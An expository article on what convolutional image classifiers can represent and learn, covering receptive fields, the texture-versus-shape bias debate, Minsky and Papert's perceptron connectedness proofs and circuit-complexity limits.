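# What convolutional networks can compute in image recognition, and whether they rely on texture and low-level features

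## How a convolutional network recognises an image, and what is claimed about its limits

A convolutional network is a neural network whose layers apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Its best-known use is image classification, in which the network takes a photograph and computes a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "Indian elephant". Yann LeCun and colleagues applied the design to document recognition in 1998, and a larger network, AlexNet, applied it to photographs in 2012. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), dates the dominance of convolutional networks in computer vision to roughly 2012 to 2020, and that of transformers to the years since 2021. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other.

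Convolutional networks are still used alongside newer designs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) compared several convolutional families, including ResNet, EfficientNet, MobileNet and ConvNeXt, with vision transformers and with CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text. All but one of the models were pretrained versions from a public software library. The study also covered medical imaging and remote sensing.

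A convolutional network classifies a whole image by combining many local measurements. Some researchers have tried to prove what such a network can and cannot compute. Others have tested whether trained networks recognise objects by their outline and the arrangement of their parts, as people mostly do, or by texture and local detail.

### From pixels to a class score

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, with 0 for black and 1 for white. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue, so a 32 × 32 colour image contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A convolutional layer keeps the pixels arranged in a grid, whereas a fully connected layer, the older kind, puts all the numbers in one long list and discards the information about which pixels were neighbours.

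Take a white vertical bar on a black ground, six pixels by six, and a 3×3 filter that Batra uses in his lecture slides at Georgia Tech:

```
   image            filter           output

0 0 1 1 0 0       -1  0  1        3  3 -3 -3
0 0 1 1 0 0       -1  0  1        3  3 -3 -3
0 0 1 1 0 0       -1  0  1        3  3 -3 -3
0 0 1 1 0 0                       3  3 -3 -3
0 0 1 1 0 0
0 0 1 1 0 0
```

The layer places the filter over the top-left 3×3 block of the image, multiplies each filter number by the pixel beneath it and adds the nine products. Each row of that block reads 0, 0, 1, so each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, and the three rows together give 3. One step to the right the rows read 0, 1, 1 and the sum is again 3. Then the filter reaches the far side of the bar, where the rows read 1, 1, 0 and the sum is −3. In general

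y(i, j) = β + Σₐ Σ_b w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b),

where x is the image, w the filter and β a constant, the bias, which is zero here. A filter of width K fits into an image of width W at W − K + 1 positions, hence four columns of output from six columns of image. This filter gives positive values where dark turns to light, negative values where light turns to dark, and zero over even areas. If the bar lay on its side, the output would be zero everywhere.

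Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* points out that the operation is strictly a cross-correlation, because a true convolution flips the filter first. The difference has no practical effect, because the network learns its filters during training. The textbook demonstrates this learning with a filter of two numbers that starts at random values. The filter is trained on one image and an edge map made from that image with a filter of 1 and −1. After ten training steps in one run, the learned values were 1.04 and −0.93.

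A rectifier then replaces every negative number in the filter's output with zero, so each row becomes 3, 3, 0, 0. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of convolutional layers would be equivalent to one large linear filter. Networks also shrink the grid, either by moving the filter more than one pixel at a time (the step size is called the stride) or by pooling, which summarises each small block by one number. Max-pooling over 2×2 blocks with stride 2 keeps the largest number in each block, so the 4×4 output above becomes two rows of 3, 0.

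A real layer applies many filters, and each produces its own output map, or channel. Each filter in the next layer extends through all of these channels. In an example from Li and colleagues, six 5×5×3 filters turn a 32×32 colour image into a 28×28 grid with six channels, where each number is a sum of 75 products plus a bias. Because a second-layer filter combines channels, it can respond to a corner, where a vertical edge meets a horizontal one. After training, first-layer filters often respond to edges at particular angles and to opposed colours, while units in deeper layers tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

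At the end, the network has to turn a grid of features into a single classification. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed doing this with global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions of the image, because fully connected layers at this point tended to overfit, that is, to fit accidents of the training images, and because an average is more robust when an object shifts within the frame. Averaging discards the information about where each feature occurred. In the worked example, the average of the rectified map is 1.5. Moving the whole bar one column to the right changes the rows of the map to 0, 3, 3, 0, with the same average. If instead only the lower half moves one column to the right, breaking the bar in the middle, the average drops only to 1.375, since the break affects just the windows that straddle it.

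In the 2013 design, each averaged map stood for one class. Later networks such as ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, average a larger set of features and add a linear classifier, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the averages. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. Because averaging and weighting are both sums, they can be done in either order, so a class's score equals the average of local scores computed at each position, plus a constant. How local these scores are depends on how much of the image each final feature draws on.

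### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect it. With L layers of filters of width K and stride 1, the receptive field is 1 + L(K − 1) pixels wide. At that rate a network of 3×3 filters would need 112 layers to span an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size. Strides shorten the way. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general formula

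r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁,

in which kₗ is the filter width of layer l and the product runs over the strides of all earlier layers. Consider two 3×3 convolutions, a 2×2 pooling layer with stride 2, and two more 3×3 convolutions. The first two layers add 2 pixels each and the pooling layer adds 1. The last two add 2 × 2 = 4 each, because one step on their grid now equals two steps on the image. The total is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 14 pixels, against 9 for the four convolutions alone.

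Araujo and colleagues use this arithmetic to calculate receptive fields of 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 (an early deep network) and 483 for ResNet-50, the last more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image. In recent networks the receptive field usually covers the whole image. Small filters alone therefore don't show that a standard modern network cannot use global shape, because its final features can depend on every pixel.

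Pixels near the centre of a unit's receptive field tend to influence its output more than pixels near the corners, because they can reach the unit by far more paths through the layers. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured this influence by the partial derivative of the unit's output with respect to each input pixel, which is the rate at which the output changes with a slight change in that pixel. For a plain stack of n layers with k×k filters, equal weights and no rectifier, the influence approaches a bell curve along each axis, with standard deviation √(n(k² − 1)/12). Twenty layers of 3×3 filters have a theoretical receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation is only about 3.7 pixels, so about 95 per cent of the influence along one axis falls within a band of about 15 pixels. The width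 of this effective receptive field grows with √n, while that of the theoretical field grows with n.

The proof covers simplified networks, and Luo and colleagues qualify it. Strides enlarge the effective receptive field considerably, the skip connections of ResNets (shortcuts that let a signal bypass layers) make it smaller, and in some deep networks it starts small and grows during training.

### Training, ImageNet and the held-out test

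The weights of the filters and of the final classifier start at random values. Training repeatedly shows the network labelled images, measures how far its output probabilities are from the correct labels, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. Most of the networks in the debate about texture were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a republished version of the 2012 AlexNet paper, describes a network trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes from the 2010 ImageNet contest. The network's top answer was wrong for 37.5 per cent of the test images, and its five best guesses did not include the correct label for 17.0 per cent. Both error rates were considerably lower than those of any earlier system.

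Such a test uses new images from the same source as the training images. A good score shows that the rule the network learned also works on new photographs of the same kind, but it doesn't show what the rule is. If the leopards in both the training and test images have spots and hardly anything else does, a rule based on spots can score as well as one based on jaws and paws.

### Texture, local shape and global shape

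Texture is a repeating surface pattern that local statistics can describe, such as fur, brickwork or elephant skin. Global shape is the overall outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts. Local shape falls between the two and consists of contours and parts that fit inside a small region of the image, such as an ear or the rim of a wheel. The clear cases are easy to sort, but researchers disagree about the borderline ones, so two researchers can accept the same experimental result and describe it in opposite ways.

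Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, meaning roughly that the statistics are the same throughout the region. By this definition, many bottles side by side are a texture, although a single bottle is an object. They accept that a texture may contain local shapes at a very fine level. They define object shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail, and they count part-level contours as shape.

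Geirhos and colleagues made a picture by filling the outline of an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. If a network labels it "clock", then by their definition it has relied on texture. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture in such pictures still contains contours and pieces of silhouette, as well as colour, so the network may be using local shape. The objection seems fair for clocks and bottles but weaker for elephant skin, which has few recognisable parts.

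Some specialists doubt that texture and shape differ in kind. "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale," the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte said in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*. On that view, the boundary between them depends on a choice of scale. Burgert and colleagues set the scale by cutting a 224-pixel image into tiles and shuffling them. They use a 3×3 grid, with tiles about 75 pixels wide, to destroy global shape, and a 6×6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, to destroy local shape too. This is workable, but the effect depends on the photograph. A distant bird may fit inside one tile, so its global shape survives the shuffle.

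### The edges-to-objects account and the leopard-print sofa

For some years, the usual account was that these networks recognise objects by their shape. In this account, early layers find edges, later layers join the edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and the last layers recognise the car. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in 2015 that the later layers "detect objects as combinations of these parts", and Kriegeskorte wrote the same year that the networks acquire complex knowledge about the shapes associated with each category. Geirhos and colleagues, who quote both, call this the shape hypothesis. Visualisations of deep units supported it, as they often highlighted object parts.

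In *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, the blogger Artem Khurshudov (2015) noted that networks could tell leopards, jaguars and cheetahs apart, which many people cannot, and that the coats alone are enough to do it. Jaguars have large rosettes with a spot inside, leopards have smaller rosettes, and cheetahs have plain spots. In a small test, he gave a photograph of a leopard-print sofa to CaffeNet, a pretrained network closely related to AlexNet, and it returned class 290, one of the big cats in ImageNet's list. He reported that services from Clarifai, Wolfram, Microsoft and Google also failed, though he said he had rotated the picture by 90 degrees for Wolfram's.

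This is weak evidence, since it comes from one sofa that he chose because he expected it to fool the network. He gives no result for the same sofa in plain fabric, which would show how much of the error came from the print. CaffeNet also had to assign the image to one of its 1,000 classes, with no option for "none of these". Still, it misclassified a sofa-shaped object that the edges-to-objects account would lead us to expect it to recognise as a sofa.

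Khurshudov's explanation combines two complaints of very different strength. The first is about data. Spotted sofas are so rare in ImageNet that a rule about spots causes almost no errors there, and enough pictures of such sofas would surely help. The second is about the architecture. A leopard's outline changes with every pose, so collecting spots from all over the image is an efficient way to find one, and convolutional filters are well suited to this. From this Khurshudov concludes that convolutional networks cannot tell a cat sitting on the floor from a cat sitting upside down on the ceiling. Either complaint would explain the misclassified sofa, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

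### Cannot represent, cannot find, did not find

A network *cannot represent* a function if no setting of its weights computes that function. Only a proof can establish this, and a single set of weights that computes the function disproves the claim. In the bar example, with that one filter, the rectifier and global averaging, both positions of the bar give 1.5, so no final classifier that receives only this number can separate the two images. This limit is specific to that network and disappears if a layer that keeps positions replaces the average.

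A weaker claim is that weights that compute the function exist, but the usual training procedure *cannot find* them with any feasible amount of data and time. Evidence for or against this comes from theorems about the difficulty of learning and from experiments that train many networks on a task whose solution is already known. Repeated failure supports the claim only for the settings tested, whereas a single success under ordinary conditions refutes it for that task.

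The weakest claim is that training *did not find* it, which concerns particular trained networks and the data they learned from. The evidence comes from altered or unusual images, such as the sofa. If a network cannot represent a function, training cannot find it, but the converse does not hold, because a trained network's failure may be due entirely to the photographs it learned from. Geirhos and colleagues found that the ResNet-50 architecture, which learned to favour texture from ImageNet, learned to favour shape when they trained it on versions of the same images with the original textures replaced. Kriegeskorte drew the same distinction when he told Quanta Magazine that the architecture can integrate local features into global shape, but that "it doesn't automatically happen" when a network trains on standard images.

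## Proofs about networks that combine only small patches

The claim that a network cannot represent a function needs a proof. For networks that add up evidence from small patches, the proofs are short, and the oldest date from the 1960s. Each proof depends on exact assumptions about how the network combines its patches, and most modern networks do not satisfy at least one of those assumptions.

### A class score as a weighted count of patches

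Suppose that each final feature of a network has a receptive field of 9×9 pixels, and that global average pooling and a linear classifier follow. Since averaging and weighting can happen in either order, the network in effect gives every 9×9 patch p a score e(p) for a class and averages these scores over the image. The layers that compute e(p) may be as many and as complicated as one likes. Patches with the same pixels get the same score wherever they lie, so one can group the sum by patch instead of by position:

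S = β + (1/N) · Σₚ n(p) · e(p).

Here N is the number of positions, n(p) is the number of times patch p occurs in the image, and β is a constant. The image enters the formula only through the counts n(p). Two images with the same patch counts therefore get the same score for every class, however differently the patches are arranged. (This assumes a stride of 1 and a blank margin wide enough to keep the border of the image out of the matter.)

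Describing an image by such counts gives a bag of local features, named after the bag of words, which describes a document by how often each word occurs. Many successful classifiers before deep learning used bags of local features. Brendel and Bethge built convolutional networks of this kind, called BagNets, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019). In their example, if wheels count as evidence for "bike", an image of five unconnected wheels and nothing else contains more of that evidence than a photograph of a bicycle, and the score does not depend on whether there is also a frame and a saddle.

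The formula has a second consequence. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be changes to two parts of an image x that lie further apart than the width of a patch. No patch contains pixels from both, so the effects on the score simply add up:

S(x + δ₁ + δ₂) − S(x) = [S(x + δ₁) − S(x)] + [S(x + δ₂) − S(x)].

### Minsky and Papert's proof about connectedness

This additivity is central to a much older argument about perceptrons, pattern-recognition machines that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s. A perceptron computes many simple features φᵢ of a black-and-white figure and outputs "yes" if the weighted sum Σ αᵢφᵢ exceeds a threshold θ. In a diameter-limited perceptron, each feature depends only on pixels within a fixed distance D of one another. The weight αᵢ can depend on the feature's position in the image, so the definition also covers a network that applies a linear classifier to the whole map of local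 features without averaging first.

A figure is connected if one can get from any black pixel to any other through black pixels that share an edge. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, proved that no diameter-limited perceptron can decide whether a figure is connected, and Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, put the result near the front of their book. The proof needs only four figures that differ at their two ends. Three long parallel lines will do. At the left end, a short stroke joins the middle line either to the top line (0) or to the bottom line (1), and at the right end there is the same choice:

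```
X00  two pieces          X01  one piece

┌──────────────┐         ┌───────────────
└──────────────┘         └──────────────┐
────────────────         ───────────────┘

X10  one piece           X11  two pieces

───────────────┐         ────────────────
┌──────────────┘         ┌──────────────┐
└───────────────         └──────────────┘
```

The lines are several times longer than D. Each feature therefore depends on pixels near the left end, near the right end, or near neither, and the score is the sum of a left part, a right part and a middle part that is the same for all four figures. Write L₀ and L₁ for the two possible values of the left part, R₀ and R₁ for those of the right part, and M for the middle. Then

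S₀₀ + S₁₁ = (L₀ + M + R₀) + (L₁ + M + R₁) = S₀₁ + S₁₀.

To recognise connectedness, a perceptron would need S₀₁ and S₁₀ above θ, making their sum greater than 2θ, and S₀₀ and S₁₁ at or below θ, making their sum at most 2θ. The two sums are equal, so no such perceptron exists. This holds however elaborate the features are within their patches, and even if a patch is tall enough to cover all three lines. As Minsky and Papert point out, the proof involves neither learning nor probability, so no amount of training data can help.

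Features that each depend on a few scattered pixels, rather than on a compact patch, can detect some properties that sound global. A figure is not convex if the point midway between two black points is white, so a perceptron can test for convexity with features that depend on only three pixels each. Minsky and Papert define the order of a perceptron as the largest number of pixels on which any one feature depends. They prove, however, that no fixed order is enough to test for connectedness as images grow.

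Their proof uses 2m + 1 rows of 4m² pixels, with every odd row black. The figure is then connected exactly when each of the m even rows contains at least one black pixel. Only the number of black pixels in each even row matters, so averaging the weights over all rearrangements within the rows does not change any answer. After this averaging, the score of a perceptron of order k is a polynomial of degree at most k in x₁, …, xₘ, the numbers of black pixels in the even rows. If xᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))², then every xᵢ is positive at t = 0, 2, …, 2m, and one of them is zero at t = 1, 3, …, 2m − 1. The score must therefore cross the threshold 2m times as t runs from 0 to 2m. Its degree in t is at most 2k, so k is at least m. According to *Perceptrons*, even a grid of 100×100 pixels with its opposite edges joined requires features that each depend on many hundreds of pixels, too many for the features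 to be meaningfully called local.

### What patch counts can compute

Sums of local evidence can answer some questions about the whole figure, such as whether its area exceeds a given number. Minsky and Papert also describe a diameter-limited perceptron that recognizes drawings consisting of exactly one triangle. It counts corners and adds a huge penalty for any patch that contains something other than blank ground, solid black, a piece of straight line or a corner. It accepts the image if the total is below four. A figure with no loose ends and at most three corners must be a triangle, unless the image is blank, which also passes. The same method works for rectangles if the corners must be right-angled and the total below five, but it cannot distinguish squares from other rectangles.

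A more surprising case is the Euler number, the number of connected pieces of a figure minus the number of holes. Gray (1971), in *Local Properties of Binary Images in Two Dimensions*, lists it with area and perimeter among the properties that one can compute by counting local patterns. The formula is

pieces − holes = pixels − adjacent pairs + full 2×2 blocks,

where a pair is adjacent if its two black pixels share an edge. It follows from Euler's relation for graphs drawn in the plane. Put a dot on every black pixel and a line between every adjacent pair. Euler's relation gives the number of regions that the lines enclose as lines − dots + pieces. Each enclosed region is either the small square in the middle of a full 2×2 block or a hole, so blocks + holes = pairs − pixels + pieces, and rearranging gives the formula.

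A network with one convolutional layer can carry out this count with four 2×2 filters. The first copies the top-left pixel of its window. The second and third add up a horizontal and a vertical pair, respectively, and subtract 1, so that after the rectifier they give 1 for a black pair and 0 otherwise. The fourth adds up all four pixels and subtracts 3. Global averaging and a linear classifier with weights 1, −1, −1 and 1 then give the Euler number divided by the number of positions.

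The Euler number still does not determine whether a figure is connected, as three small examples show. The ring is a 3×3 square without its middle pixel.

| Figure | Pixels | Adjacent pairs | Full 2×2 blocks | Euler number | Connected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Ring of 8 pixels | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Ring and a separate pixel | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 | no |

The hole in the ring cancels the extra piece. The same happens in the four long figures. X00 and X11 each consist of two pieces, but one of the pieces is a closed loop, so they have Euler number 1 like the other two. If an image is guaranteed to have no holes, its Euler number is the number of pieces, and a perceptron can recognise connected figures by checking that this number is below 2. Doroudi (2025), in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*, notes that this exception surprised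 Minsky and Papert at first and is less well known than their negative result. Minsky and Papert also proved that if a property survives all stretching and bending of the figure, a perceptron of fixed order can recognise it only if it depends on the Euler number alone.

### Any classifier on top of the counts

The proof with four figures relies on a linear last step. Minsky and Papert's "fundamental counter-example", the task of accepting only images with exactly one black pixel, shows how much this matters. Adding one black pixel to a blank image must raise the perceptron's score above θ. Adding a second one far away raises the score again, because the features near it change just as they would on a blank image. A perceptron that accepts each pixel alone therefore also accepts the pair. A classifier that can apply two thresholds to the area can do the task easily, by checking that the area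 is above 0 and below 2. Likewise, if the patches are tall enough to span the three parallel lines, averaged features can record which kind of left end and which kind of right end an image contains. A small non-linear classifier can then classify all four figures correctly by checking whether the two kinds differ.

Proving a limit that holds for every classifier therefore requires two images with exactly the same patch counts. All the averages are then the same for both images, and so is anything the network computes from them. One place to look for such a pair is the cover of *Perceptrons*, which shows a single curve beside a double one. According to *Hiding Figures*, a post on a personal website, Minsky and Papert chose the design because people also have trouble telling which is which.

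In a simpler pair of images, the first shows the outline of a block letter U, drawn as a closed line one pixel thick. The U is 60 pixels wide and 60 high, with a notch 20 wide and 30 deep cut into the top. The second image is the same size and shows the outlines of two separate rectangles, drawn with the same line, each 30 wide and 45 high and at least 20 pixels apart. (All lengths run from corner pixel to corner pixel.) Both images contain eight corners, two in each of the four possible orientations. The horizontal strokes add up to 120 pixels in both images (60 + 20 + 20 + 20 for the U and 4 × 30 for the rectangles), and the vertical strokes add up to 180 (60 + 60 + 30 + 30 for the U and 4 × 45 for the rectangles).

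No 9×9 patch can contain two corners or two parallel lines, because these are always too far apart to fit in one. A patch without a corner is either blank or crossed by one straight line from edge to edge. Each corner lies in 81 patches. Along a stroke of length L, there are L − 9 positions where a patch misses both corners, and at each position the line can run through any of the patch's nine rows or columns.

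| What the 9×9 patch contains | U outline | Two rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| A corner | 8 × 81 = 648 | 8 × 81 = 648 |
| A horizontal line only | 9 × (120 − 36) = 756 | 9 × (120 − 36) = 756 |
| A vertical line only | 9 × (180 − 36) = 1,296 | 9 × (180 − 36) = 1,296 |

The counts also agree for each position of the line or corner within the patch, and all other patches are blank. So no classifier that receives only averages of features from 9×9 patches can tell one closed curve from two. The same drawings work for patches up to 20×20. If they are enlarged by a factor of 1.8, they work for patches of 33×33, the largest that Brendel and Bethge used, and still fit into an image of 224×224 pixels.

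Patch counts can tell the two images apart once the shapes are filled in. A solid U has two inward corners, where three quarters of a small patch is black, while solid rectangles have none. The Euler numbers are then 1 for the U and 2 for the rectangles. The limit therefore applies to particular pairs of images, many of them drawn to demonstrate it, and not to global shape in general. It doesn't establish how many of the differences between ordinary photographs show up in the counts.

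### How deep networks escape, and the effective receptive field

Both arguments hold unless a network applies a non-linear step to features from distant parts of the image before it discards their positions. Deep convolutional networks do this by putting many more layers of filters and rectifiers before the final average, so that a single unit can depend on both ends of a long figure and respond only if the ends differ. Minsky and Papert remark that connectedness is computable if a feature may depend on every point of the image, and they exclude such features only because nobody would call them local. Their theorem therefore does not apply to ResNet-50, whose receptive field is more than twice as wide as its usual input.

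That removes an obstacle but doesn't show how a network with a given number of layers would decide whether any figure is connected. The natural method is to follow lines step by step. Minsky and Papert describe a program that does this while storing only two positions at a time. It scans the image pixel by pixel. After the first black pixel, each time the scan passes from white to black, the program traces the boundary from that point. If the trace reaches a pixel that comes earlier in the scan, the boundary belongs to a piece the program has already found, and the scan resumes. If the trace returns to its starting point without reaching an earlier pixel, the program has found a second piece. The number of steps grows with the figure, whereas a convolutional network has a fixed number of layers.

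Even when a unit can depend on distant pixels, they may have little influence on it. Most of the influence comes from a central region called the effective receptive field. In a plain stack of n layers, the width of this region grows as √n, while the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to n, so the effective field's share of it shrinks as 1/√n. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, the width grew roughly as n to the power 0.56 and the share fell as n to the power −0.43, close to the predicted exponents of 0.5 and −0.5.

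Luo and colleagues also measured two trained ResNets. One classified the 32×32 photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection with 89 per cent accuracy. Its theoretical receptive field was 74 pixels wide, but its effective field did not fill the image even after training. The other labelled street scenes pixel by pixel and had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and nearly 150 afterwards. Both effective fields grew considerably during training, so part of their initial narrowness came from the random starting weights. The researchers also tried starting weights that were larger towards the edges of each filter. This made training 30 per cent faster in a few cases, but the benefit was not always significant. In their analysis, the influence of pixels across the field keeps its bell shape whatever the weights.

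Widening the filters enlarges the effective field more than adding layers does, because the field grows in proportion to filter width but only with the square root of the number of layers. By the formula for equal weights, fifteen layers of 3×3 filters have a theoretical field of 31 pixels and an effective field with a standard deviation of about 3.2 pixels. A single layer with a 31×31 filter has the same theoretical field, but the standard deviation is about 8.9 pixels. Some convolutional networks of the 2020s use filters this large.

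The old theorem applies only if distant pixels have exactly zero influence, so a small effective receptive field is not enough. If a network classifies the four long figures correctly, with every score at least a margin m away from the threshold, then S₀₁ + S₁₀ − S₀₀ − S₁₁ must be at least 4m. Any interaction between the two ends, however weak, can therefore allow some positive margin. The derivatives that Luo and colleagues computed do not measure this interaction, because they describe the effect of changing one pixel at a time. Brendel and Bethge tested for it more directly by blanking out patches of photographs, first one at a time and then together, and comparing the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. They found few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart in VGG-16, and more in deeper, more accurate networks. VGG-16 can represent such interactions, because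 it has a receptive field of 212 pixels followed by fully connected layers that combine all positions. Its nearly additive behaviour is therefore a result of training.

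## Proofs about depth, size and worst-case difficulty

Once a unit can depend on every pixel, patch counts no longer limit what a network can compute, but the number of layers and units still may. Results about such limits from circuit complexity, the study of how large and deep a circuit must be for a given task, also apply to neural networks. Most of these results describe what happens as images grow without bound, and they concern the hardest possible image rather than a typical photograph.

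### Circuits and their classes

A Boolean circuit computes an output bit by passing n input bits through gates connected without loops. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any of them is, and a NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth measures how long the computation takes if every gate works as soon as its inputs arrive.

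Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a task such as deciding whether a figure is connected needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Complexity classes sort tasks by how fast these circuits must grow with n. The definitions below follow *Circuit Complexity Bounds for Visual Autoregressive Model* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2025). In all four classes, circuit size is polynomial, meaning at most about nᶜ for some fixed c.

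| Class | Depth | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant | AND and OR with any number of inputs, NOT |
| TC0 | constant | the same, plus threshold gates |
| NC1 | proportional to log n | AND and OR with two inputs, NOT |
| TC1 | proportional to log n | the same as TC0 |

A threshold gate gives 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, for some fixed k. Each class in the table contains the one above it. The first two differ because of parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, but circuits with threshold gates can do so in four levels. For each k, one gate tests whether at least k inputs are 1. Exactly k inputs are 1 if the gate for k gives 1 and the gate for k + 1 gives 0, and a final OR gate gives 1 if this holds for any odd k. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, although most specialists expect it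 to be.

### Why a network of fixed depth lies in TC0

A threshold circuit can simulate a convolutional network step by step if the number of layers stays the same as the image grows, the number of units grows polynomially, and each weight and output has a limited number of bits.

1. Each filter output is a sum of products plus a bias. Ke and colleagues restate an earlier result that constant-depth threshold circuits can add or multiply n floating-point numbers, even if each number has polynomially many bits. The circuit rounds the result at the end.
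2. The rectifier needs one AND gate for each bit, which lets the bit through if the sign is positive.
3. Max-pooling compares every pair of numbers in a block at the same time and passes on the one that loses no comparison.
4. Global average pooling is a sum divided by the number of positions.
5. The final classifier is another weighted sum, and choosing the label with the highest score is another maximum.

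If imitating one layer takes at most c levels of gates, then L layers take at most cL levels, which is a constant. Polynomially many units with polynomially many gates each make a circuit of polynomial size. The whole network therefore lies in TC0. The assumption about precision holds in practice, because actual networks store their numbers in 32 bits or fewer.

Ke and colleagues prove the same for an image generator that combines convolutions with transformer blocks, and cite earlier proofs for several kinds of transformer. The limits of TC0 therefore also apply to vision transformers of fixed depth and limited precision.

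Parity is not one of these limits. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute it only with a feature that depends on every pixel, but a small non-linear classifier on top of a global average is enough. If s is the number of black pixels and r the rectifier, then

f(s) = r(s) − 2r(s − 1) + 2r(s − 2) − 2r(s − 3) + …

equals 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for s = 0, 1, 2, 3. A filter that copies each pixel, a global average, one hidden layer with a unit for each term and a linear output will compute it. Whether training can find such weights is a separate question.

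### The conditional limit on connectedness

Connectedness may be a real limit. The reason is that one can draw logical formulas as figures:

```
   A AND B                  A OR B

                          ┌──[A]──┐
●──[A]──[B]──●          ●─┤       ├─●
                          └──[B]──┘
```

Each bracket stands for a gap in the line, and a black pixel fills the gap if the statement in the bracket is true. A black path then joins the two end points exactly when the formula is true. Larger formulas work the same way, with a whole drawing in place of each bracket.

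A circuit in NC1 has depth c · log₂ n and gates with at most two inputs. Making a separate copy of a gate for each gate it feeds turns the circuit into a formula with at most 2^(c · log₂ n) = nᶜ inputs. One can also move all the NOT gates to the inputs, because "not (A and B)" is the same as "not A or not B". The drawing of this formula is an image of polynomial size, in which each pixel is fixed, or equals one input bit or its opposite. Making the drawing therefore takes almost no computation, so a network that can tell whether two marked points are connected, at every image size, can solve every problem in NC1.

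*Grid Graph Reachability Problems* (Allender, Barrington and colleagues, 2005) proves this for grid graphs, in which lines run only between horizontal and vertical neighbours on a grid. In technical terms, reachability in undirected grid graphs is NC1-hard. The paper first proves that a more restricted problem with one-way lines is hard, by combining square drawings in series for AND and in parallel for OR. It then reduces that problem to the undirected one.

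Whether the whole figure is in one piece is a slightly different question, because the drawing may contain loose fragments. If A and B are both false in the left-hand figure, the bit of line between them touches neither end. Replacing every "A and B" with "A and (B or not A)" prevents this, because the two formulas have the same truth value and the two parts of the longer one are never false together. Every black pixel then belongs to a piece that touches one of the two ends, so the figure is connected exactly when the formula is true. The number of inputs may triple at each level instead of doubling, but the image is still of polynomial size.

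If networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size could decide connectedness for images of every size, then connectedness would lie in TC0, and so would every problem in NC1. Since NC1 contains TC0, the two classes would be equal. Like the theorem about local patches, this result limits what networks can represent, but it depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

Even equality of the two classes might not be enough. Allender and colleagues note that nobody has found an NC1 circuit for grid reachability, and suggest that its difficulty may lie between NC1 and L, the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to log n. Blum and Kozen showed that the problem belongs to L. Minsky and Papert's boundary-tracing program illustrates why, since it stores only two positions, each of which takes about log₂ n bits. The problem is equivalent to deciding who has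 won a finished game of Hex, in which each player tries to join two opposite sides of a board of hexagons.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) makes a related argument about general graphs. If NC1 is smaller than L, undirected reachability on these graphs lies outside TC0, provided that one simple algorithm can generate the circuits for all sizes. The grid result is the relevant one for images, because lines in general graphs, unlike those in a flat black-and-white figure, can cross without meeting.

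### Depth that grows with the logarithm of the image size

One way to decide connectedness is to mark a black pixel and let the mark spread to its black neighbours, one step at a time. One or two convolutional layers with 3×3 filters can carry out each step. The number of steps depends on the figure. If every other row of a 224×224 image is black and short links join the rows alternately at the left and right, the black pixels form one winding line of 25,199 pixels. A mark that starts at one end needs 25,198 steps to reach the other.

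A faster method doubles the path length it checks at each step. Let R₁(u, v) be 1 if u and v are the same black pixel or black neighbours, and let Rₖ(u, v) be 1 if a black path of at most k steps joins them. Then R₂ₖ(u, v) is 1 if Rₖ(u, w) and Rₖ(w, v) are both 1 for some midpoint w. The circuit tests all midpoints at once with AND gates and combines the results with an OR gate, so each doubling takes two levels. About log₂ n doublings cover every path in an image of n pixels. A last step checks that every pair of black pixels is joined.

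This puts connectedness in TC1, and the obstacle no longer applies if the number of layers can grow with log n. Rectifiers can implement the gates. For values of 0 and 1, r(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and 1 − r(1 − a − b − …) computes "a or b or …". A convolutional network can store the table of pairs in its channels once it has shrunk the grid to a single position.

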